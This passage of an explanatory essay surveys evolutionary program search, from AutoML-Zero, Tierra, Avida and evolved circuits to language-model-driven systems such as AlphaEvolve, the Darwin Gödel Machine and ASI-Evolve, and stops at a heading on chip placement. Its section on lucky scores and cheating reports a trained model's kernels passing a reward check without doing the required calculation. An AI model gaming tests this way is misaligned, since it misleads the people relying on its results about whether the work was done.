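Good programs are very rare in this space. Even for the easy task of fitting a linear formula to data, only about one random program in 10 million beat the standard method, and for other simple tasks the figure could be one in 10<sup>12</sup>. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Evolution also succeeded on data that no linear formula fits, where random search found nothing. This is good evidence against Yampolskiy's comparison of evolutionary search to guessing, at least where partial solutions earn partial credit.

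The best-known result came from that last task. Small neural networks with random weights had generated the data, and the evolved program had to imitate them. When there was only one network to imitate, the evolved program contained that network's weights. When there were up to 100 different networks, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced code that learned the weights from examples by backpropagation. But Real and colleagues had limited this search to the operations that a two-layer network needs and had fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution, which left evolution to arrange the operations.

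A separate and much larger experiment lifted these restrictions. The programs started empty, and two of their three parts could use 58 different operations. The task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, it tested between 9 and 43 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The next table shows the percentage of pictures that the best evolved program and two hand-designed methods labelled correctly, on the original pictures and on three other collections.

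| Pictures | Linear method | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (used in the search) | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The winning program used several techniques that researchers had also invented, such as adding noise to its input and making predictions with the sum of all the weights it had held during training. Evolution also adapted programs to the amount of data and training time available. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise inside the network, which helps to prevent a program from merely memorising its examples. With 800 examples, none of 30 did. When training time was short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks as training goes on, compared with 3 of 30 when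 there was plenty of time.

A two-layer network is a weak baseline, however. The best image networks of the time relied on convolution, which applies the same small filter all over a picture, and the evolved programs could not express it. The programs also had no loops, so evolution would have to discover each further layer of a network separately. Before the final test, people had to work out which numbers in the program needed tuning.

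Later work that doesn't use language models as designers has increased the size of the search more than the share of the design left to evolution. For example, Sarkar and colleagues evolved a small language model in 2025, but people had chosen its architecture and evolution adjusted only the weights.

### Worlds without a goal

People set the task in all these experiments. Gregor and Besse (2021) argue in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* that this makes the experiments quite unlike natural evolution, because a search with a fixed objective ends with a few similar designs that are good at one thing. Artificial life researchers have tried to reproduce nature's variety in a computer.

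The ecologist Thomas Ray described the first famous attempt, Tierra, in 1991. Its organisms were short programs that copied themselves within a shared memory. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) notes that Ray had to design the first organism by hand. It was 80 instructions long. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted old programs to make room.

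Parasites about half as long as the original program soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying and ran their neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts followed, and then hyperparasites, which exploited the parasites. None of these had been specified in advance. But according to Gregor and Besse, the process "eventually peters out". Tierra's ecology became complicated, but its organisms were very simple. The programs tended to get shorter, because a short program copies itself faster, and one that could still reproduce unaided had only 22 instructions.

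*Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google, removed the need for Ray's handmade ancestor. Its experiments started with random programs that could overwrite one another, and self-copying programs often appeared without any reward for copying. This makes evolution look easier to start than Tierra suggested, but it doesn't explain how to keep complexity rising afterwards.

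### Avida and the value of small rewards

Tierra inspired the physicist Christoph Adami, who arrived at Caltech in 1992. He wanted a digital world where he could run controlled experiments, as biologists do with bacteria. *Digital Evolution* describes how he and a group of undergraduates built one, called Avida. They would leave it running overnight and sometimes find in the morning that a bug in their code had led evolution down a strange path.

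In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study how complex features evolve. Their organisms could copy themselves from the start. Performing logical operations on numbers earned them extra processor time, which let them reproduce faster. The hardest of the nine rewarded operations was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which outputs a 0 when both of its inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program for it that the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

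"The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" (Lenski et al., 2003) describes an experiment on 50 populations of 3,600 digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Organisms earned rewards for performing EQU, a logic operation that checks whether two inputs match bit by bit, and for eight simpler operations. Harder operations earned larger rewards. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. It evolved in none of 50 further populations in which only EQU earned a reward.

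Both experiments used the same organisms, instructions and mutations, so the small rewards made the difference, as partial credit did for the string of 100 bits. The populations reached EQU by different routes, and EQU could still evolve when particular simpler operations earned no reward. Some mutations along the way were harmful when they first appeared, so an evolutionary path can exist even if not every step is an improvement.

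But Lenski and his colleagues knew beforehand that EQU could be built from simpler operations, and they chose the rewards accordingly. EQU was also the hardest operation that Avida rewarded, though organisms could still become more efficient after it evolved.

### POET's growing obstacle courses

POET keeps adding new challenges so that the ladder has no fixed top. Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested it with simulated two-legged walkers on a flat screen, each paired with its own obstacle course. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), a later study that used POET to evolve robots' bodies as well as their controllers, divides the process into three steps:

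1. Every so often, the computer mutates courses whose walkers have reached a minimum score, producing new courses. If no walker has reached it, the computer skips this step.
2. It improves each walker on its own course.
3. It tests every walker on every course. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the best visitor takes the resident's place.

The third step lets a walker use on one course what it learned on another. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on one knee. Its copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. A descendant of this copy then returned to the flat ground and beat the walker that had stayed there. More practice on flat ground might never have produced the upright gait, because the shuffle already worked.

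POET's walkers solved many courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not. They also solved courses that a walker could not learn by practising on steadily harder versions of the target course. This supports Stanley's claim that the useful stepping stones are hard to choose in advance.

It is less clear whether POET can go on like this. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the first test world was limited and that nobody had a general measure of open-ended progress. It proposes counting the new courses that the system both creates and eventually solves. By this count, the original POET levelled off, while an improved version with a richer way of describing terrain was still making progress when the run ended. But the courses consisted only of ground to walk over, and even an endless variety of terrain would not require a walker to plan a week ahead or understand a sentence.

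### The circuit that used its own chip

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex published an experiment in which he evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit users can change by loading new settings. It had 64 rows of 64 cells, and each cell could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. Thompson evolved his circuit in a ten-by-ten corner of this grid. A string of 1,800 bits determined what these hundred cells did and how they were connected, so there were 2<sup>1800</sup>, or about 10<sup>542</sup>, possible settings.

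The circuit had to tell apart two tones, electrical signals of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock to time the cycles, but Thompson provided none. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, but even one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. The circuit therefore had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than the delay in any of its parts.

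Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, fed the chip five half-second bursts of each tone in a random order, and measured the average output voltage. The larger the difference between the averages for the two tones, the higher the score. The best string survived unchanged, and the computer produced the rest of the next generation by recombining strings and making about three mutations per child. Each test took five seconds, so a generation of 50 took about four minutes and the full run of 5,000 generations took more than two weeks.

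Early in the run, the best circuit mostly passed its input straight to its output. After about 3,500 generations the output was steady and correct. Thompson then held cells at a fixed value, one after another, and found that fewer than 40 of the 100 mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or stray electromagnetic effects.

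Engineers design such chips so that each cell is either on or off, and they ignore what the voltage does in between. Evolution could use the in-between behavior because circuits were scored on a physical chip. Any property of the silicon could raise the score, including ones the manufacturer neither intended nor controlled.

For the same reason, the circuit worked poorly outside the conditions in which it had evolved. When Thompson loaded the same settings into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit performed worse and took about a hundred more generations to recover. It worked properly only within the range of about 10°C that had occurred in the laboratory during the run. The test had never included other corners, chips or temperatures, so evolution had not selected for circuits that worked in those conditions. Thompson later scored each candidate on several chips at different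 temperatures and evolved circuits that worked on all of them, but this required more testing of each candidate.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a similar surprise in 2002 when they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own. Some of the evolved circuits turned out to be radios that picked up a signal from nearby computers instead.

### An antenna in orbit

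Evolution in simulation avoids the quirks of one piece of hardware, provided the simulation is accurate. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center used it to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. Each candidate was a list of instructions for bending and branching a wire, and a standard program calculated how well the resulting antenna would send and receive in the required directions. The winning antenna looked like a mangled paper clip a few centimetres tall. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the antenna had to work in different directions, so the group adjusted the fitness function and had a new design within about a month. NASA launched the satellites in March 2006, and the evolved antennas worked.

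A few years earlier, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University had built working machines from designs evolved in simulation. Lemley, in *Machines that Think*, describes how their program evolved creatures made of rigid and extending bars, selecting those that moved fastest across a floor. After several hundred generations, a rapid-prototyping machine built the winners, which crawled as intended.

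Both problems suited evolution. The designs had few parts, physics provided a reliable test, and a slight improvement to a wire or leg slightly raised the design's score. Such searches level off, but this hardly matters to an engineer who only needs a good design. Lemley reports that a program for planning the movement of whisky casks in Scotland got close to its best plan after about 200 generations. Running it for many more hours might then improve efficiency by half a per cent.

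### Why evolved circuits stay small

Circuits that calculate are harder to evolve, partly because testing them can take so long. Around 2000 Julian Miller and his colleagues evolved circuits that multiplied two three-bit numbers with fewer components than the usual designs. Such a circuit has six input bits, so a complete test needs only 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, cases. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers, which is a small part of an ordinary processor, has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs. At a billion cases a second, a complete test of one candidate would take 585 years. Testing a sample is much faster, but evolution may then produce a circuit that gives wrong answers for inputs outside the sample.

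Engineers get around this by understanding the design. They build a large multiplier from small parts they have already checked, then prove the whole is correct without trying every input. Nobody can easily do this for a circuit like Thompson's, whose parts affect one another in ways that do not appear on any diagram.

The number of possible designs grows quickly too. At 18 bits per cell, Thompson's whole chip would need a string of nearly 74,000 bits. The length would not matter much if every correct bit raised the score, but in a large circuit most changes break something. Yampolskiy quotes a handbook chapter on the same difficulty in mechanical engineering. As a design gains parts, evolution needs a way to protect good parts from further mutation, especially if they help only in combination. People therefore evolve a fan blade or the shape of a wing rather than a whole engine or aircraft.

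*Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, a study of digital organisms, similarly states that evolutionary algorithms now rival human designers on problems from steering finless rockets to patching software bugs, but that their solutions tend to be limited in complexity.

### Yampolskiy's challenge

Yampolskiy claimed that nobody had ever evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He calls a program non-trivial if an experienced programmer of average ability would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" means that the search does not start from a working version, though it may use existing code libraries. He invited researchers in the field to refute him with an experiment.

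Yampolskiy's favourite example is a 2017 preprint by Becker and Gottschlich, whose title describes an AI that creates software autonomously. Their system needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi", which still had random characters after the useful part. A program that prints "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy admits that choosing this unreviewed paper may be unfair, but he considers it typical. He also cites a survey in which genetic programming researchers complained about outdated and trivial test problems in their field.

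*AutoML-Zero* appeared two years after Yampolskiy's challenge and comes closest to meeting it. Its best program started from nothing, and inventing it would surely take an average programmer more than an hour. But people supplied the three-part structure and the loop that feeds in the examples, and they tuned the result. Yampolskiy could reasonably object that this was human help. By that standard, though, few human programmers work without help, since someone else usually writes the specification and the tests.

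He offers two explanations for the failure, one better than the other. One is a lack of computing power. He collects estimates of the computation that life on Earth has performed, including one of about 10<sup>50</sup> operations based on copying DNA and building proteins, and concludes that computers are nowhere near fast enough. They may be too slow to rerun all of evolution, but that doesn't explain why nobody has evolved code that a programmer could write in an hour, which should require far less computation.

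His other explanation is that working programs are scattered through a vast space with no gradual path between them, like the string that scores only when it is perfect. This fits the evidence better. *AutoML-Zero* may have made as many as 43 trillion trials, but that is only enough to get about 45 yes-or-no choices all right by luck.

The main reply to Yampolskiy is that the path is missing because of the fitness function. One participant makes this argument in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a Peaceful Science internet forum discussion of his article. The participant points out that Yampolskiy himself concedes the difficulty of testing complex software: a test has to cover every way people might use the software, so it may be as complex as the software. The participant also cites 2007 work with Avida by Robert Hazen and others as evidence that evolution generates complexity when the fitness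 landscape is more like those in biology. Yampolskiy answers that human programmers face the same vague specifications and still succeed. The participant replies that programmers use intelligence, not evolution.

A forum post is a weak source, but the 2003 Avida experiment supports its main point that evolution can build complex things when the test rewards the right intermediate steps. This is of limited help in evolving a mind, because nobody knows which steps to reward.

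Yampolskiy similarly thinks that genetic programming is unlikely to produce human-level intelligence. He thinks it more likely that an intelligent machine, once people have built one by other means, will make genetic programming work. Such a machine could recognise, as a person can, what is promising in a half-finished program, even if the program doesn't run.

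## Does it help when language models write the mutations?

Language models already have some of the judgement that Yampolskiy thought genetic programming needed. Several research groups now use them to write the mutations, and such searches have improved Google's data centres, its training software and a circuit in its AI chips. But the models learned to program from code that people wrote, so these searches are very different from blind evolution.

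### One turn of the loop

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the method to Evolution through Large Models, a system in which Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model trained on code to write the changes. Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Each candidate is a program that outputs the position and radius of every circle. One turn of the loop goes like this:

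1. The computer picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs. It favours high scores but sometimes takes a weaker program that works differently.
2. It writes a prompt that contains the problem, the parent's code and score, and often a few other programs from the archive.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which may be a few changed lines or a whole new program. If the parent arranges the circles in a grid, the edit might add a standard optimisation routine that adjusts the radii.
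4. The computer runs the new program, checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, and adds up the radii to get the score.
5. If the program works and scores well enough, it goes into the archive with its score.

Some systems keep the archive varied by dividing it into separate populations, or by balancing a program's score against features such as its length and complexity, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes.

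Random changes to a program usually break it. Suppose adding the optimisation routine takes five new lines, which are useful only together. If each line could take a thousand forms, random mutation would need about 10<sup>15</sup> trials to produce all five at once. A language model trained on many programs in which such lines occur together may write all five at the first attempt.

Stronger models also seem to need fewer attempts. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, generated millions of programs in a search, while its successor AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the difference remarkable. But each attempt costs more than a random mutation such as flipping a bit, which costs practically nothing. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, paid $20 for 500 to 800 generations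 of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of this kind, or about 3 or 4 cents each.

The prompt also brings in human knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes the best known result, a warning that a regular hexagonal pattern may not be the best, and a recommendation to use an optimisation library. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt, and it reached its best published result every time. With a prompt that left out most of the hints, it did so in one run out of three. Three runs per prompt is a small sample, but the difference suggests that some of the success credited to the search may come from the prompt.

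### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is *AlphaEvolve*, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ones. A person supplies a starting program and the test. By the time of the announcement, Google had already used several of the results in its own computing.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve produced a simple formula for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula scores how suitable each machine is for a job. Google had used it for more than a year and reported that it recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. Because the formula is short, engineers can read and correct it, which they could not do with Hillis's sorting programs.

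AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel, a small routine that does much of the arithmetic in a larger program. This one multiplies large tables of numbers (matrices) while Google trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide each multiplication into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that. According to Google DeepMind, automated experiments did in days what would have taken experts weeks.

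The third result is a simpler arithmetic circuit for Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip built for AI. People had already optimised the circuit heavily. AlphaEvolve rewrote its code in Verilog, a language engineers use to specify circuits, and removed bits that the calculation did not need. The new version had to pass checks that it still gave the right answers, and Google then included it in a forthcoming TPU. Google DeepMind gave no figure for the space or power this saved.

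AlphaEvolve avoided the testing problem that limited Miller's evolved multipliers because it started from a circuit that already worked and made a change that engineers could verify with their usual methods. The change was useful, but people had designed nearly all of the circuit.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said there that it had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. If so, a model trained on human designs can still surprise experts. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Outside computing, it helped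 a neural network find workable settings for electricity grids in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Google opened AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to customers generally in July 2026.

These figures are mostly Google's own. Outsiders can more easily check the mathematical results. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One of the improved answers was to the question of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions. The best known arrangement had 592, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Mathematicians have proved only that the number cannot exceed 868.

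Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, found the gains in Google's computing impressive but doubted that some of the mathematics was important. AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. But some of the 48 multiply complex numbers, and each of those takes three ordinary multiplications. Davis calculates that the new method needs between 50 and 144 multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers, so it is slower than the old one. He also asked Google to publish how much human time and computation each result took, including the failures.

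Evolutionary search with a language model can take considerable human time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They were designing the fitness landscape by trial and error while AlphaEvolve searched it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

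AlphaEvolve works on whatever program a person gives it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to the program that writes the changes. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

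The search evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. The language model stays the same. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the computer picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent analyses the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature, and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then attempts 10 programming tasks, and the more promising agents attempt up to 200. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, including those that score badly.

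After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that requires repairing real Python projects. The first agent had solved 20%. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues then gave the evolved agents a different test or a different language model, to see whether the improvements carried over:

| Agent and test | First agent (% solved) | Evolved agent (% solved) |
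|---|---|---|
| Evolved and tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Evolved and tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested there with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested there with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

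On 200 tasks, chance alone would typically move a score of 50% by three or four points, so the gain on SWE-bench is real. The improvements were sensible changes a programmer might have made. The agent learned to view a few lines instead of a whole file, to replace specific text, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. Making several attempts uses more computation per task, which may account for part of the gain.

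Two controls tested the design of the search. In one, the first agent wrote all the modifications, so later agents could not use their improvements to write better changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the other, the search kept no archive and built each new agent from the latest working one, so a bad change held back everything after it. Both controls ended with lower scores than the full system. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, because they scored worse than their own parents. It would have discarded some steps towards EQU in Avida for the same reason.

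The controls are good evidence that keeping an archive and letting the agents edit themselves helped in this search. But a run took about two weeks to produce 80 agents, and Zhang and colleagues could not say whether a longer run would keep improving them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that in Hyperagents, another successor, the agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

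### ASI-Evolve and the parts of an AI system

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around a language model. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) searched for better model architectures, training data and training algorithms, which is closer to what the self-improvement argument needs.

Testing one candidate here means training a model, which can take tens or hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, so Xu and colleagues made two additions to reduce the number of poorly chosen trials. The first is a library of human knowledge. For the architecture search, it held about 150 entries drawn from 100 research papers. The second is a program that condenses the long records of each experiment into a short report, which the language model can consult in later rounds.

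The architecture search concerned attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other, so twice as much text takes four times as much work. Linear attention only doubles the work. The system started from DeltaNet, a linear design by human researchers. Over 1,773 rounds it produced 1,350 candidates, and 105 of them beat DeltaNet. The best beat it by 0.97 points on the benchmarks. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* gives 0.34 points as the comparable gain from human design. It concludes that the system was nearly three times faster, but the figures compare the size of the improvements, not speed.

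About one candidate in 13 beat the human design, a far higher share than among the random programs in *AutoML-Zero*. The two searches are too different to compare exactly, but much of ASI-Evolve's success rate clearly comes from starting with a good design and a library of research. The best of 1,350 candidates may also be ahead partly by luck, especially when its lead is under one point.

In the other two areas, the evolved method for cleaning training data raised the average benchmark score by 3.96 points and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 18 points. The evolved training algorithms beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, by up to 12.5 points on one set of competition mathematics problems, but by at most about 5 points on another set of hard mathematics problems.

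In Clune's terms, ASI-Evolve searches for architectures and learning algorithms but does not invent the problems used to test them. According to New Atlas, lead researcher Xu Weixian told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the group does not pursue blind evolution because "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans".

### How much does the evolution add?

A language model can write good programs without evolution, so measuring what the search contributes requires comparing it with asking the same model for many programs and keeping the best. Gideoni and colleagues did this on nine mathematical problems that Google had given to AlphaEvolve, using Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem for every method.

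In the simpler of their two baselines, the model writes each program independently. The other, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, has the model write a batch of programs, removes those that fail to run, and includes a random few of the rest in the prompt for the next batch. It uses scores only at the end, to pick the best program found.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The next table shows results for the five problems where a higher number is better. AlphaEvolve's results come from Google, which probably spent much more and supplied more expert knowledge.

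| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

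Results were similar elsewhere. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation tasks. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a purpose-built system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions, but independent sampling beat it in only two. Showing the model its earlier programs, as sequential sampling does, therefore seems to help with some kinds of work. This is still a weak form of evolution, because new programs descend from old ones that passed a minimal test, much as with Stanley's mazes and maze-solvers. At these budgets, elaborate rules for choosing parents added little.

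How people stated the problem mattered more than which search method they used. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, lower numbers are better. Every method, including AlphaEvolve, had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. Every method they ran then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

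However, the evolutionary part may still matter. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem. On the touching-spheres problem, no method they ran came near AlphaEvolve's 593, and they could not test AlphaEvolve itself because Google has not released its code. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of Google's technical paper, says that results on that problem and on matrix multiplication became significantly worse when the system kept returning to the starting program instead of building on its own improvements, and also worsened when it used only small language models. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the tests concern problems in which a good answer may need many successive steps.

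Experiments with larger budgets have not settled the question. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple evolutionary method was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, with hundreds of dollars spent per experiment. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system did better than ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. That comparison included only evolutionary systems, so it doesn't show whether any of them beats repeated sampling.

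### Lucky scores and cheating

A search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep designs that score well for the wrong reason, the simplest being luck. Gideoni and colleagues had three automated methods design agents for competition mathematics, where an agent is a series of calls to a language model. The accuracy of the winning designs fell by more than 10% between the questions used to choose them and a new set. Designs that asked the model several times and took the most common answer lost only about 5%, and scored higher than all the winners on the new set.

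If 50 designs all have a true accuracy of 40% and each is tested on 100 independent questions, their scores will typically differ from 40% by about five points, and the best will score about 51%. The search will then appear to have found an 11-point improvement when there is none. Gideoni and colleagues reduced this problem by retesting the most promising designs on more questions, which takes less computation than testing every design thoroughly.

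Cheating is harder to remove, because the same design will pass the faulty test every time. Sina Tech's *AI到底能不能自己造AI？* (2026) describes a case from the development of iCoder-27B, a model for industrial programming. An agent powered by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran much of the training. One type of task was to write fast kernels for graphics processors, and a program rewarded kernels that gave the right numbers. Some of iCoder-27B's kernels passed without doing the required calculation. They included a token piece of new code but called an existing library to do the work, or they copied input values to the output unchanged.

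This was reinforcement learning rather than evolution, but the score played the same role as a fitness function and failed much as Thompson's test had when it rewarded the quirks of a single chip. The agent responded by giving no reward unless the kernel performed the required computation. One set of tasks allowed programs to leave parts of the work to the library, so the agent had to fit the rule to each kind of task. The project also found that a limit on question length had silently removed more than two-thirds of the tasks from one validation set, a fault that involved no cheating.

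AlphaEvolve's best results come from problems where cheating is difficult. A computer can check exactly whether two circles overlap, and chip engineers have reliable ways to check an altered circuit. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* states that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, either a computer must be able to confirm the proof or an expert must check the result. Neither kind of check extends easily to a test of general intelligence. Zhang and colleagues add that when an agent keeps modifying itself and the benchmark omits something important, such as safety, problems with it could grow over successive generations.

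### What stays fixed

In all of these systems, people choose the goal and the test, and the search does not replace the language model that writes the changes:

| System | What changes | What writes the changes | Goal and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program | Gemini models | Supplied by the user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and instructions | The agent, with a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Existing programming benchmarks |
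| ASI-Evolve | Designs, data and training methods for other models | A language model with a library of research | Supplied by the researchers |
| iCoder-27B | The weights of a new model | An agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol | Supplied by human experts |

The iCoder project went furthest in one respect, because what the agent learned from its experiments ended up in a model's weights. But this was a different, more specialised model than the one that powered the agent.

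A fixed language model limits which changes the search can propose. Zhang and colleagues accept that their system cannot go far beyond the abilities of the model inside it. They suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training code and train a new model, which they left out because it takes so much computation. A fixed test sets another limit, because SWE-bench could not guide further improvement once an agent solved all its tasks. Zhang and colleagues propose evolving the tasks along with the agents, as POET did with its obstacle courses. In their system, the agents also could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

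## What do computers already do in designing chips?

AlphaEvolve's new TPU circuit was a small change to a chip that people had otherwise designed. Designing a whole chip takes many stages, and conventional software has done much of the detailed work for decades. Designers now use AI systems at nearly every stage, but most of these systems do not use evolutionary search, and people still decide what to build.

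### From specification to factory

Each stage of chip design traditionally has its own experts, and the whole process can take months or years, according to Fermilab (2026), an American physics laboratory that needs special chips for research. Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip* (2026) reports that large cloud companies spend roughly two years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a custom chip.

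| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The customer and the designers agree what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power | People |
| Architecture | Designers choose the main parts and how data moves between them | People, though AI systems can now suggest and test alternatives |
| Register-transfer level (RTL) | Engineers write code that states what the circuit stores and calculates in each clock cycle | People, and increasingly AI systems |
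| Verification | Engineers run tests and proofs to find cases in which the RTL does the wrong thing | People or AI systems choose the tests and fix the errors, and conventional programs run the tests |
| Synthesis | A program turns the RTL into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a NAND gate | A conventional program, with people or AI systems choosing its settings |
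| Placement and routing | Programs position all the parts and connect them with wires | Conventional programs, though AI systems place some large blocks |
| Sign-off | Programs check timing, power, interference between wires, and the factory's rules | Conventional programs check, and people approve |
| Tape-out and manufacture | The company sends the finished layout file to a factory, which makes the chip | People |

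Engineers call the software for these stages electronic design automation (EDA). A large chip has billions of transistors, so nobody could place and wire them by hand. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues note in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised) that researchers have studied how to place the biggest blocks for well over half a century. One program they describe, RePlAce, treats the parts of a circuit like electric charges that repel each other when they are too close together. To spread the parts out, the program chooses their positions by following the slope of a formula that people wrote.

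The main EDA companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, added machine learning to their tools in the early 2020s. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* explains that the updated tools try many ways of implementing a design that engineers have already finished, and use the results of earlier runs to choose which to try next. By 2024 Cadence and Synopsys had announced that customers had completed hundreds of designs with these tools. The newest systems can operate several tools in turn, read the results, change the design and try again.

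### How AlphaChip places blocks

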